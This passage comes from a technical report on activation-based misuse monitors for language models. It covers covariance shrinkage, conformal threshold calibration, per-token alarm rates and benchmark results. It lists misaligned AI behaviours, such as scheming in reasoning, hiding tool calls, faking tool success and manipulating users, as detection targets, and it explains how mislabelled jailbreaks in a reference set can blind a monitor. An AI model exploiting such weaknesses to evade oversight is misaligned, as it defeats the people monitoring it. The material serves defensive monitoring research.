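Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue by the same rule, which has at most two adjustable numbers. Non-linear shrinkage keeps the estimated principal directions but corrects each eigenvalue according to where the others lie. Robinson and Latimer give the standard form, which replaces an eigenvalue λ with

δ(λ) = λ / ( [1 − c − πcλH(λ)]² + [πcλw(λ)]² )

where w is the density of the estimated eigenvalues and H(λ) = (1/π)∫ w(t)/(t − λ) dt. H is negative for the largest eigenvalues, because the others all lie below them. This makes the denominator larger and the corrected value smaller. For the smallest eigenvalues, H is positive and the correction goes the other way. The result approximates the true variance along each estimated direction, which is the best value for minimising error in the entries once the directions are fixed.

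The best correction depends on how error is measured. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, studied 26 error measures and showed that each has its own best rule. With d = 4096, n = 5,000 and a noise variance of 1, for example, a single direction with true variance 3 has an estimated eigenvalue of about 4.2. The rule that minimises squared error in the covariance entries reduces this to 2.1, the one for the entries of the inverse reduces it to 1.6, and the one that minimises the largest error in any direction reduces it to 3.

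Detecting harmful inputs is another aim again. For Hotelling's T² test, where M is the corrected inverse and δ a possible harmful shift, Robinson and Latimer choose M to maximise

(average of δᵀMδ over the expected shifts) / (standard deviation of benign scores)

Applying the same ratio to linear shrinkage gives the detection-optimal strength of 0.19 in the table above. A builder has to specify in advance which shifts to expect. Robinson and Latimer consider shifts equally likely in every direction, and shifts that tend to follow the benign covariance and are therefore harder to detect.

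In simulations with 200 coordinates and 300 examples, their method's advantage grew as the variances became more unequal. Across their experiments, it had up to 50% more power than the leading alternatives at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. They set each method's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, so the gain comes from ranking examples better.

The gain mostly disappeared on real data. The task was to detect people in a laboratory from 182 signal-strength readings from wireless sensors, with 200 to 300 reference examples. The version designed for shifts in every direction did worse than several alternatives at 200 examples. The version designed for hidden shifts roughly tied with Ledoit and Wolf's non-linear method, although the two gave quite different eigenvalues. Choosing a good aim clearly matters in theory, but several estimators may perform almost equally well in practice.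 The theory also requires more examples than coordinates, and neither experiment used language-model activations.

### Shrinkage under heavy tails

Oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) chooses the strength in a way that depends on the Gaussian assumption. *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (2009) starts from the strength that would be best if the true covariance were known. For Gaussian data, this depends only on the trace of Σ and the trace of Σ². The method fills in both from its current estimate, recalculates the strength, and repeats. The repetitions settle at

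ρ = 1 / ((n + 1 − 2/d)φ), or 1 if that is smaller

φ = (tr(Σ̂²) − tr(Σ̂)²/d) / ((1 − 2/d)tr(Σ̂²) + tr(Σ̂)²)

For the four benign points, OAS gives φ = 0.32 and a shrinkage strength of ρ = 0.78, while Ledoit-Wolf gives 0.14. They disagree because the four points are all the same distance from the mean. OAS assumes Gaussian data, which in two dimensions would vary a lot in distance, so it assumes much more sampling noise than these points contain. *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions* (Lewis, 2026) corrects for this by comparing the observed variance of the squared distances with the Gaussian value, 2tr(Σ̂²). Here the observed variance is 0 and the Gaussian value is 41, and the correction lowers ρ to 0.14, exactly matching Ledoit-Wolf.

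With heavy tails the error goes the other way, and OAS shrinks too little. Lewis simulated 60 examples with 120 coordinates and measured the error in the estimated covariance relative to the size of the true one:

| Data | Sample covariance | OAS | Corrected OAS | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.78 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Ledoit-Wolf still works with moderately heavy tails because it estimates the noise in the sample covariance from the examples. *Optimal High-Dimensional Shrinkage Covariance Estimation for Elliptical Distributions* (Ollila, 2017) reports that a method designed for elliptical distributions, which include the multivariate t, often does significantly better than Ledoit-Wolf in simulations. All these methods require a finite fourth moment, so they can fail when tails are very heavy. A builder can also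 use a robust scatter estimate such as Tyler's, but it needs shrinkage to work when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

Massive activations cause a more serious problem because they distort the shrinkage target. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have variance 1, and the remaining one is 17,664 in one prompt out of a thousand and close to zero in the rest. That coordinate's variance is about 312,000, which raises the average variance τ from 1 to 77. With 20,000 examples, Ledoit-Wolf gives a shrinkage strength of about 0.05, which raises the estimated variance of every ordinary coordinate from 1 to about 4.6. The squared distances of most benign prompts then fall below 1,000, and the chi-square threshold flags almost only the prompts with the massive value.

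If the ordinary coordinates have unequal variances, adding the same amount to each variance also makes the monitor much less sensitive to changes along low-variance directions. Clipping the massive values first avoids this. Rescaling each coordinate to variance 1 before shrinking, as Balachandran does with his 77 features, also avoids it, but the monitor stays insensitive to small changes in the massive coordinate.

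### Results on language models

The most direct measurements come from hallucination detection, not misuse. Lee, Seo and Lim compared linear classifiers on factual and hallucinated answers, averaging over three models and three datasets:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference between class means | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
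| The same probe after full whitening | 0.790 |

Using a shrunk covariance was much better than ignoring the covariance, but fully whitening the data before training the probe was worse than ignoring it. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, making the probe's penalty 1,000 times stronger than the usual default raised AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. A classifier restricted to three directions beat the full logistic probe with 200 examples or fewer, but the full probe did better with 500 or more.

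Shrinkage LDA sometimes beats a probe. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, classified short texts by topic or intent, using 2 to 10 labelled examples per class. The inputs were embeddings, which are vectors a model produces to represent whole texts. The comparison included a tuned logistic probe and a nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class with the closest mean. On embeddings from E5-Mistral, which is built from a decoder-only language model like those behind chat assistants, shrinkage LDA won in all 16 combinations of dataset and sample size. It beat the probe by an average of 3.1 percentage points and nearest centroid by 7.1.

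On BGE-large, which reads text in both directions, shrinkage LDA was worse than nearest centroid in all 16. For example, these are the accuracies on a set of 77 kinds of banking question with five examples of each:

| Embedding model | Nearest centroid | Tuned probe | Shrinkage LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral, 4,096 coordinates | 60.2% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| BGE-large, 1,024 coordinates | 84.6% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

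Shrinkage LDA kept its lead when Qu projected E5-Mistral's embeddings down to 1,024 dimensions, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference. More examples reduced the benefit, at least for a closely related regularised method. With 10 examples per class, that method's gain over nearest centroid on the banking questions was 14.7 points larger on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large. With 30, it was 11.4 points larger. E5-Mistral was the only decoder-based model in the study, so the result may not hold for others.

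Qu also found a good reason to avoid a pseudo-inverse when examples are scarce. With equal numbers of examples per class, the pseudo-inverse in several variants of an older discriminant method discarded exactly the directions that separated the class means. What remained was so arbitrary that changing only the number of processor threads shifted accuracy by up to 12 points, and by 57 points for one variant. Adding a ridge removed the problem.

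### What shrinkage cannot repair

Shrinkage changes the covariance matrix used to compute squared distance, but the monitor still models the activations as one ellipsoidal cloud. It therefore doesn't correct the errors caused by heavy tails and separate clusters, which would remain even if the covariance were known exactly.

**Signal in high-variance directions.** Balachandran's detector already used Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage in the tests where ordinary distance often beat whitened distance. The formula for the shrinkage intensity ρ does not depend on where the harmful inputs lie.

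Shrinkage doesn't make it correct to treat unequal class covariances as equal, and shrinking each one separately can create a difference that isn't there. With the 1/j spectrum, 20,000 benign examples and 200 harmful ones, Ledoit-Wolf gives shrinkage strengths of 0.0025 for the benign class and 0.20 for the harmful class. If the true covariances are identical, the harmful class will appear to have much more variance in its low-variance directions. Estimating one covariance from both classes avoids this, but it also ignores any real difference.

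When traffic changes, even a perfect estimate of last month's covariance can be wrong for this month's prompts, and so can the direction that separates the classes. Lee, Seo and Lim found that the directions from factual to hallucinated answers were nearly perpendicular across their three datasets, with an average cosine of 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of the same dataset. On Mistral-7B, probes trained on one dataset and adapted to another with 500 of its examples averaged an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the second dataset from the start.

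## What false-positive rate will a threshold deliver in use?

A threshold set using scores from benign examples that weren't used to fit the density model gives close to the intended false-positive rate, however the activations are distributed, as long as new traffic resembles those examples. New traffic often differs from them. In published tests of activation monitors, thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign inputs flagged between 0.6% and 27%, and one meant to flag 1% flagged 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

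### Three sources for a threshold

A builder who wants to flag 1% of benign inputs can take the threshold from the chi-square formula, from the scores of the examples used to fit the Gaussian, or from the scores of benign examples kept out of the fit. The table compares them for exactly Gaussian activations with d = 4096:

| Source of the threshold | Threshold with 20,000 examples | New benign inputs flagged | Threshold with 200,000 examples | New benign inputs flagged |
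|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square formula | 4310 | nearly all | 4310 | 9% |
| 99th percentile of training scores | about 4290 | nearly all | about 4310 | 9% |
| 99th percentile of held-out scores | about 5450 | 1% | about 4400 | 1% |

The first two fail because estimation error inflates the distances of new inputs, which average about 5150 with 20,000 examples.

Unlike the formula, training scores reflect the real shape of the distribution. In the heavy-tailed t example, their 99th percentile is near the correct 7680 if the builder has enough examples to estimate the covariance almost perfectly. Training scores correct for heavy tails but not for estimation error, while held-out scores correct for both.

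Holding back 1,000 of 20,000 examples makes the monitor only slightly worse at ranking inputs. The factor √(1 − d/n), which governs how well it ranks them, falls from 0.892 to 0.886.

### The conformal rule

Conformal methods turn any score into a decision with a known error rate by comparing ranks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the version that suits a one-class monitor. For a new input with score s and n held-out benign examples, the builder computes

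p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and flags the input if p is no larger than the target rate. With 1,000 held-out examples and a 1% target, the monitor flags an input when at most nine held-out scores are as high, since (1 + 9)/1,001 is just under 0.01. In other words, the threshold is the tenth-highest held-out score.

This works because, if the new benign input's score and the 1,000 held-out scores all come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,001. Its chance of being in the top ten is therefore 10/1,001, or about 1%. This result doesn't depend on a Gaussian assumption, the covariance or the number of coordinates, so a monitor with a badly estimated covariance still has the right false-positive rate, but it catches fewer harmful inputs.

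The builder has to fix the scoring formula before looking at the held-out scores. A builder who tries ten layers and keeps the one whose held-out scores look best has used those scores in the fit, and needs new held-out data to set the threshold.

The 1% is also an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low, and the monitor then keeps that error for as long as the threshold stays in place. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the delivered rate, which for continuous scores is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1) times the target, rounded down. For 1,000 examples and a 1% target this is Beta(10, 991). The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%:

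| Held-out examples | Delivered rate for a 1% target (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With fewer than 99 examples, ℓ is zero and the rule can't flag anything at all.

A builder who wants more than an average guarantee can set the threshold at a stricter rank. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, chooses the rank so that the false-positive rate in use stays below the target with 95% confidence. With 1,000 benign examples and a 1% target, this moves the threshold from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest, which lowers the average false-positive rate to 0.5% but also reduces recall. The method needs at least 59 independent benign examples for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target.

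*ConformalGuard* (2026) compares calibration methods for language models that act as classifiers. When test data resembled the calibration data, conformal calibration stayed within a 1% false-positive target, while the alternatives missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average and the worst overshot by 3.0 points. But with 1,000 held-out scores, the conformal threshold and the plain 99th percentile differ by at most one rank, so a builder who already uses held-out scores has little to change.

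### When traffic differs from the held-out set

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured false positives when the held-out prompts used to set a threshold are tidier than real ones. They tested four detectors that read a model's internals and one that reads only the text, on four chat models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then counted false positives on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts.

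On ToxicChat, a logistic probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of benign prompts, depending on the model, and MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2%. MTK is a non-Gaussian detector that compares a prompt's activation at each layer with those of benign and malicious reference prompts. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, so most of the excess must come from the difference between the calibration prompts and the test prompts.

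Recalibrating on real prompts corrected the false-positive rate but lowered recall. With a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK flagged between 3.2% and 5.4% of other ToxicChat prompts. The logistic probe's recall, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, dropped from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Part of the original recall had come from a threshold that flagged too many prompts of every kind. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 42% recall, although the best average AUROC was 0.96.

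Recall can also change abruptly near the threshold. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, MTK's recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If harmful scores bunch together like this, a modest error in the threshold can make the monitor miss most of the attack prompts it would otherwise catch.

Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks, and such fixed test sets do not measure how well a monitor detects inputs chosen to look ordinary.

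### Scoring every token

Many monitors score every token and raise an alarm if the highest score crosses the threshold. This can catch a short harmful passage that an average over a long conversation might hide, but one odd token can also trigger an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages a probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens. One of the designs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

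Each token gives a benign conversation another chance to cause a false alarm. If a conversation has m tokens, each token has false-positive rate p, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Gao calculates that with a 5% false-positive rate per opportunity, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% over 5 opportunities, 40% over 10 and 64% over 20. At 1% per token, a benign conversation of 300 tokens would raise an alarm 95% of the time.

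Tokens in a conversation aren't independent. Without knowing how they depend on each other, we can only say that the false-positive rate per conversation lies between p and mp (capped at 100%), where p is the rate per token and m is the number of tokens. For 300 tokens at 1%, that range is 1% to 100%. The builder therefore has to calibrate on whole conversations, by taking the maximum score in each held-out conversation and applying the conformal rule to those maxima. A thousand conversations then give 1,000 calibration scores, however many tokens they contain.

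The held-out conversations also need to be similar in length to those in use. Suppose every held-out conversation has 300 tokens and the threshold flags 1% of these conversations. If tokens were independent, the same threshold would flag about 10% of conversations with 3,000 tokens. Length can also change the scores themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalise poorly to long ones, and that attention probes, a common design, raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

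In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) calibrated their threshold on whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. Their monitor is a small recurrent network that reads a model's activations at every token. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions, and the monitor flagged 5.44% of benign test sessions from the same sources. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from other sources, some of them about a million tokens long.

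The low false-positive rate on coding traffic probably reflects the difficult cybersecurity sessions used for validation. It means the threshold is stricter than coding traffic requires. A builder who served only coding users could lower the threshold and catch more misuse within the same 5% false-positive limit.

Gao had the opposite problem with AgentDojo, which tests AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Each unit was one task that the agent attempted ten times. Gao used 100 benign units to set a threshold that should, with 95% confidence, flag no more than 10% of benign units. It flagged 14 of 75 new benign units, or 18.7%. If the new tasks had come from the same distribution, an excess that large would have occurred about once in 600 tries. Calibrating on the right unit was necessary here, but the threshold still failed when the tasks changed.

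### How many alarms are genuine?

Even a threshold that delivers a false-positive rate of exactly 1% can produce mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles one million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has this false-positive rate and 50% recall. The monitor will flag 50 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 200 will be genuine.

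If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, lowering F does much more for this share than raising R:

| False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
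| 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 0.005% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The last two rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold on the same monitor would also lower recall. A false-positive rate of 0.005% is also hard to calibrate. The conformal rule needs 19,999 held-out conversations before it can flag anything at that level, and about 200,000 to reach the same relative precision that 1,000 conversations give at 1%.

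The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can control this rate using conformal p-values, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers the problem. But the procedure can't make up for a small held-out set. With 1,000 held-out scores, around 1,000 of a million benign conversations will score above all of them by chance. These get the same p-value as the most extreme harmful conversation, so the procedure can't pick out the 100 harmful ones.

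How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. Cunningham and colleagues use a first stage that needs little compute to decide which exchanges a more compute-intensive classifier should examine. In one version, the first stage sent on about 10% of traffic, which would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal. Their final system, which uses a linear probe as its first stage, ultimately flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. In the example above, 0.05% would be 500 alarms a day. If 50 of those were genuine, a reviewer would find one real case in every ten alarms.

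Another option is to test a batch of prompts together. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* tests whether the hidden states of a batch are distributed differently from those of an attack-free reference. This could reveal a campaign of similar attacks that can't be detected from any single prompt. Benign prompts can still dilute the signal from harmful ones, as the paper notes. If 100 in a million conversations are harmful, a random batch of 10,000 contains one on average.

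### The MOOD benchmark

It is hard to test whether a one-class monitor catches misuse that nobody anticipated, as it is supposed to. Commercial guard models (language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe) are trained on so much safety data that researchers can't easily tell what would be new to them. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues addressed this problem with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and held out seven kinds of failure for testing.

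The training prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. A language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model scored their harm to produce the safe and unsafe labels. To check that the seven failures were absent from the training data, Feng and colleagues used another model to search for them. It flagged 0.3% to 7.8% of conversations, depending on the failure, and they attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

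For the one-class part, they fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's activations on safe training conversations, reading the last token at the final layer. They then combined the two monitors by adding a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. They chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the seven new failures played no part in the choice. The threshold was the score that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations exceeded. These are the results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B:

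| Failure | Conversations | Recall, guard model alone | Recall with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Pretending that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded | 1,458 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 1,488 | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming in the written reasoning | 1,006 | 37.1% | 47.7% |
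| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 784 | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Average of all eight | | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, on which recall hardly changed. Over the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Another table gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the same combination, so the exact gain is a little uncertain. But the distance helped at all six model sizes Feng and colleagues tried, by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

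Jailbreaks improved most, by 18 points. Insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools stayed below 10%, even though they look very different from the training data to a human reader. When Feng and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to activations from the original Gemma model instead of the fine-tuned guard, average recall was only 39.4%, barely above the guard model alone. A Gaussian fitted to an unmodified chat model's activations may therefore not produce the larger gain.

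The benchmark also contains 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when the Mahalanobis distance was added. The target false-positive rate was still 1%, and the monitor met it on familiar safe conversations.

An overall false-positive rate could easily hide this. If 1% of a service's benign traffic were in Swahili, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to about 2%, but half of all false alarms would fall on Swahili speakers. The cause here is that the group is missing from the reference set, though a wrong pooled variance can also burden one group unfairly.

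Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the examples used to fit the Gaussian. The false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

### Why 20 examples can be enough

The effect of 20 examples among tens of thousands is surprisingly large. Feng and colleagues don't derive it, but the covariance formula probably explains it.

Suppose that Swahili conversations differ from the others by a fixed shift δ, and write D = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ for the squared distance of their centre when the reference set contains none of them. Now let them make up a fraction e of the set, with the same spread around their own centre as the others have around theirs. The mean moves to μ + eδ, and the covariance becomes

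Σ + e(1 − e)δδᵀ

The added term increases the variance along the shift. Inverting the new matrix with the Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard identity for this kind of change, gives the new squared distance of the Swahili centre:

(1 − e)²D / (1 + e(1 − e)D), or about D/(1 + eD) when e is small

Take a reference set of 40,000, roughly half the size of the MOOD training set, with 20 Swahili examples. Then e is 1/2,000:

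| Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 667 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 |
| 100,000 | 1,961 |

Small shifts hardly change, while large ones shrink a lot. However far away the group was, the squared distance from its centre to the mean can't end up above about 1/e, which is 2,000 here. The same effect made a massive activation harmless when it occurred in one prompt out of ten.

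Whether a squared distance of 2,000 is small enough depends on how much benign distances vary. If activations were exactly Gaussian with d = 4096, the 1% threshold would be only about 214 above the mean, so an extra 1,667 would still set off an alarm, and the builder would need a couple of hundred Swahili examples rather than 20. But Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, which is 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, and an extra 1,667 is unremarkable in that range. So 20 examples may have been enough partly because distances varied far more than a Gaussian predicts. The remaining 7.6% also fits an incomplete repair, since the formula corrects only for the shift that Swahili conversations share, not for unusual features of individual ones.

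The formula also suggests why recall didn't suffer. The extra variance lies along δ, so a harmful shift that is perpendicular to δ after whitening keeps its full distance. A harmful request written in Swahili may be harder to catch, because the language itself no longer makes the monitor likely to flag it. None of the seven test sets consists of harmful Swahili conversations, so the benchmark doesn't measure this.

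### Harmful examples among the benign ones

The algebra is the same if the 20 examples are harmful. Suppose a labelling error puts 20 jailbreaks of one type into a benign reference set of 40,000. Only one label in 2,000 is wrong, but the squared distance of that type's centre can no longer exceed about 2,000, and the monitor may miss every similar jailbreak. Feng and colleagues recommend adding benign anomalies to the reference set once someone has verified them. That verification needs care, because a single mistaken batch can have this effect.

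Detectors that also use harmful reference examples have a related difficulty, because their recall can depend on which examples are chosen. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling one family of jailbreaks. On Llama-3, the change raised recall for that family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average recall for the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for the targeted family from 44% to 32% and average recall for the others from 47% to under 10%.

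Harmful examples can also get into the held-out set, where they raise the threshold instead of distorting the covariance. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this often pushes the false-positive rate well below the target, because the contaminating examples usually score higher than the rest. Suppose ten of 1,000 held-out conversations are harmful and score above all the benign ones. The tenth-highest score, which sets the threshold, then belongs to a harmful conversation. The monitor flags almost no benign traffic and misses any harmful input that scores lower than those ten. A builder can check for this by reading the 20 or 30 highest-scoring held-out conversations.

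## How do Gaussian monitors compare with other ways of reading activations?

A single Gaussian ranks inputs about as well as more elaborate detectors that also learn only from benign examples, although some of these detectors catch more harmful inputs at a low false-positive rate. A linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples catches far more, as long as new harmful inputs resemble the labelled ones. The misuse monitors that large developers have described in detail are also classifiers trained on labelled examples.

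### One-class detectors on six models

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues compared one-class detectors on six chat models, from Qwen2-1.5B to Gemma 4 26B. The roughly 206,000 safe examples for each model included maths and coding problems, general-knowledge questions, ordinary instructions, harmless items from safety benchmarks and the model's own refusals of attacks. The team fitted each detector to 80% of these examples and measured false positives on the rest. They measured recall on about 314,000 unsafe examples per model, which consisted of requests for harmful content, toxic or hateful language, and attacks from eight methods.

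The alternatives to the single Gaussian included a mixture of 10 to 100 Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). Each Gaussian in the mixture had a diagonal covariance, so it did not model correlations between dimensions. The SVM learned a curved boundary around most of the safe data.

Chen and colleagues also proposed two methods that use a sparse autoencoder, which converts each activation into 16,384 features, most of them zero. Both methods sort the safe examples into clusters. The frequency method keeps the features most often active in safe data and adds up the differences between a new input and its nearest cluster's centre on those features. The reconstruction method finds the features needed to reconstruct each cluster's activations, then measures how badly those features reproduce the new activation.

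These are averages over the five larger models and the three kinds of unsafe content:

| Detector | Trained on harmful examples | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | No | 0.893 | 48% |
| Diagonal Gaussian mixture | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| One-class SVM | No | 0.858 | 44% |
| Sparse features, frequency | No | 0.904 | 47% |
| Sparse features, reconstruction | No | 0.909 | 62% |
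| Linear probe on raw activations | Yes | 0.978 | 85% |
| Linear probe on sparse features | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |

Across six models, the single Gaussian's recall ranged from 26% on Qwen2-1.5B to 64% on Gemma, while the sparse-feature probe's ranged from 88% to 96%. The probe on raw activations is a fairer comparison because it uses the same inputs as the Gaussian. Its recall ranged from 69% to 93%, so most of the sparse-feature probe's advantage comes from the labels and some from the features.

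A shortage of safe examples probably doesn't explain the Gaussian's low recall. With about 165,000 examples for at most 4,096 coordinates, errors in the covariance reduce the separation between benign and harmful scores by only about 1% by the earlier formula, if the examples are independent. More flexible detectors weren't always better. Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map safe inputs close to a single point, averaged an AUROC of 0.49 on the larger models, which is no better than guessing.

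Chen and colleagues chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. This matters most for methods with many settings. On Ministral 8B, the frequency method had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. Someone building a monitor with only benign examples couldn't know to choose 50. The single Gaussian had little to tune besides a small ridge term, so its results are probably closer to what that person would get.

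The choice of layer can affect performance more than the choice of detector. On Gemma, the frequency method's AUROC on the attacks rose from 0.828 at layer 25, which Chen and colleagues used for their main results, to 0.963 at layer 12. They didn't repeat this layer comparison with the Gaussian monitor.

### How similar AUROCs hide different recall

The mixture beats the single Gaussian by only 0.010 in average AUROC but by 13 percentage points in recall. On Ministral 8B, the two measures rank three of the detectors in opposite orders:

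| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.892 | 46% |
| Diagonal Gaussian mixture | 0.881 | 66% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 | 69% |

AUROC is recall averaged over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 5% are a twentieth of that range, so they can contribute at most 0.05 to the AUROC.

Suppose one monitor scores 70% of harmful inputs above every benign input, and its scores for the other 30% are distributed like those of benign inputs. Its AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and its recall at a 5% false-positive rate is 71.5%. Another monitor scores every harmful input above exactly 85% of benign inputs. Its AUROC is also 0.85, but its recall at a 5% false-positive rate is zero, because 15% of benign inputs score higher than any harmful one.

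The one-class SVM on Ministral looks like the first of these monitors. If it detected two of the three kinds of unsafe content perfectly and the third no better than chance, its average AUROC would be 0.83 and its recall 68%, almost exactly the measured values. Other patterns could produce the same averages. Either way, builders should measure recall separately for each kind of harm.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study of jailbreak detection, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues average recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and recall at any single rate too noisy.

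### Harmless text of a new kind

Chen and colleagues' frequency method did badly on harmless text that its safe examples didn't cover. They tested it on sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help from a public conversation dataset. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the method flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. When they counted the new examples as benign, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the method tended to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than harmful ones.

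Chen and colleagues fixed most of this by recalibrating the scores with a small labelled sample, made up of 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. For each cluster, they fitted a formula that multiplies the score by one number and adds another. If a cluster had few labels, they kept its formula close to one fitted to all clusters together. AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the method flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text.

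One per cent of this collection is about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones, more than some builders will have. Even about ten examples of each kind raised AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

The recalibration works because harmful examples and new harmless examples fall into different clusters. On every model, half of the harmful examples fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell into one to three other clusters. The labels therefore largely identify which clusters are dangerous, which makes the recalibrated method partly a supervised classifier. The labelled and test examples came from the same sources, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect a new type of attack.

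Chen and colleagues don't report this test for the single Gaussian. The single Gaussian may well have the same weakness, since one fitted to another model's activations flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations in the MOOD benchmark. But the same remedy won't work, because a single Gaussian has no clusters to recalibrate, and applying one increasing function to every score doesn't change the ranking. The builder has to add examples of the new text to the benign reference set instead.

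### Densities without a single ellipsoid

Other one-class detectors do not assume that benign activations form a single ellipsoidal cloud. They can represent clusters, gaps and curved shapes, but they have to estimate more from the same benign examples.

#### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour detectors assume nothing about the overall shape of the benign distribution. The local outlier factor, a method from 2000, compares how crowded the benign examples are around a new input with how crowded they are around its neighbours. In simplified form, it finds the k closest benign examples, averages their distances from the input, and divides the result by those neighbours' average distance to their own k closest benign examples. A ratio near 1 is ordinary, while a ratio of 3 means the input lies in a much emptier region than its neighbours.

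The local outlier factor can therefore detect an input in the gap between two clusters, which a single Gaussian may score as perfectly typical.

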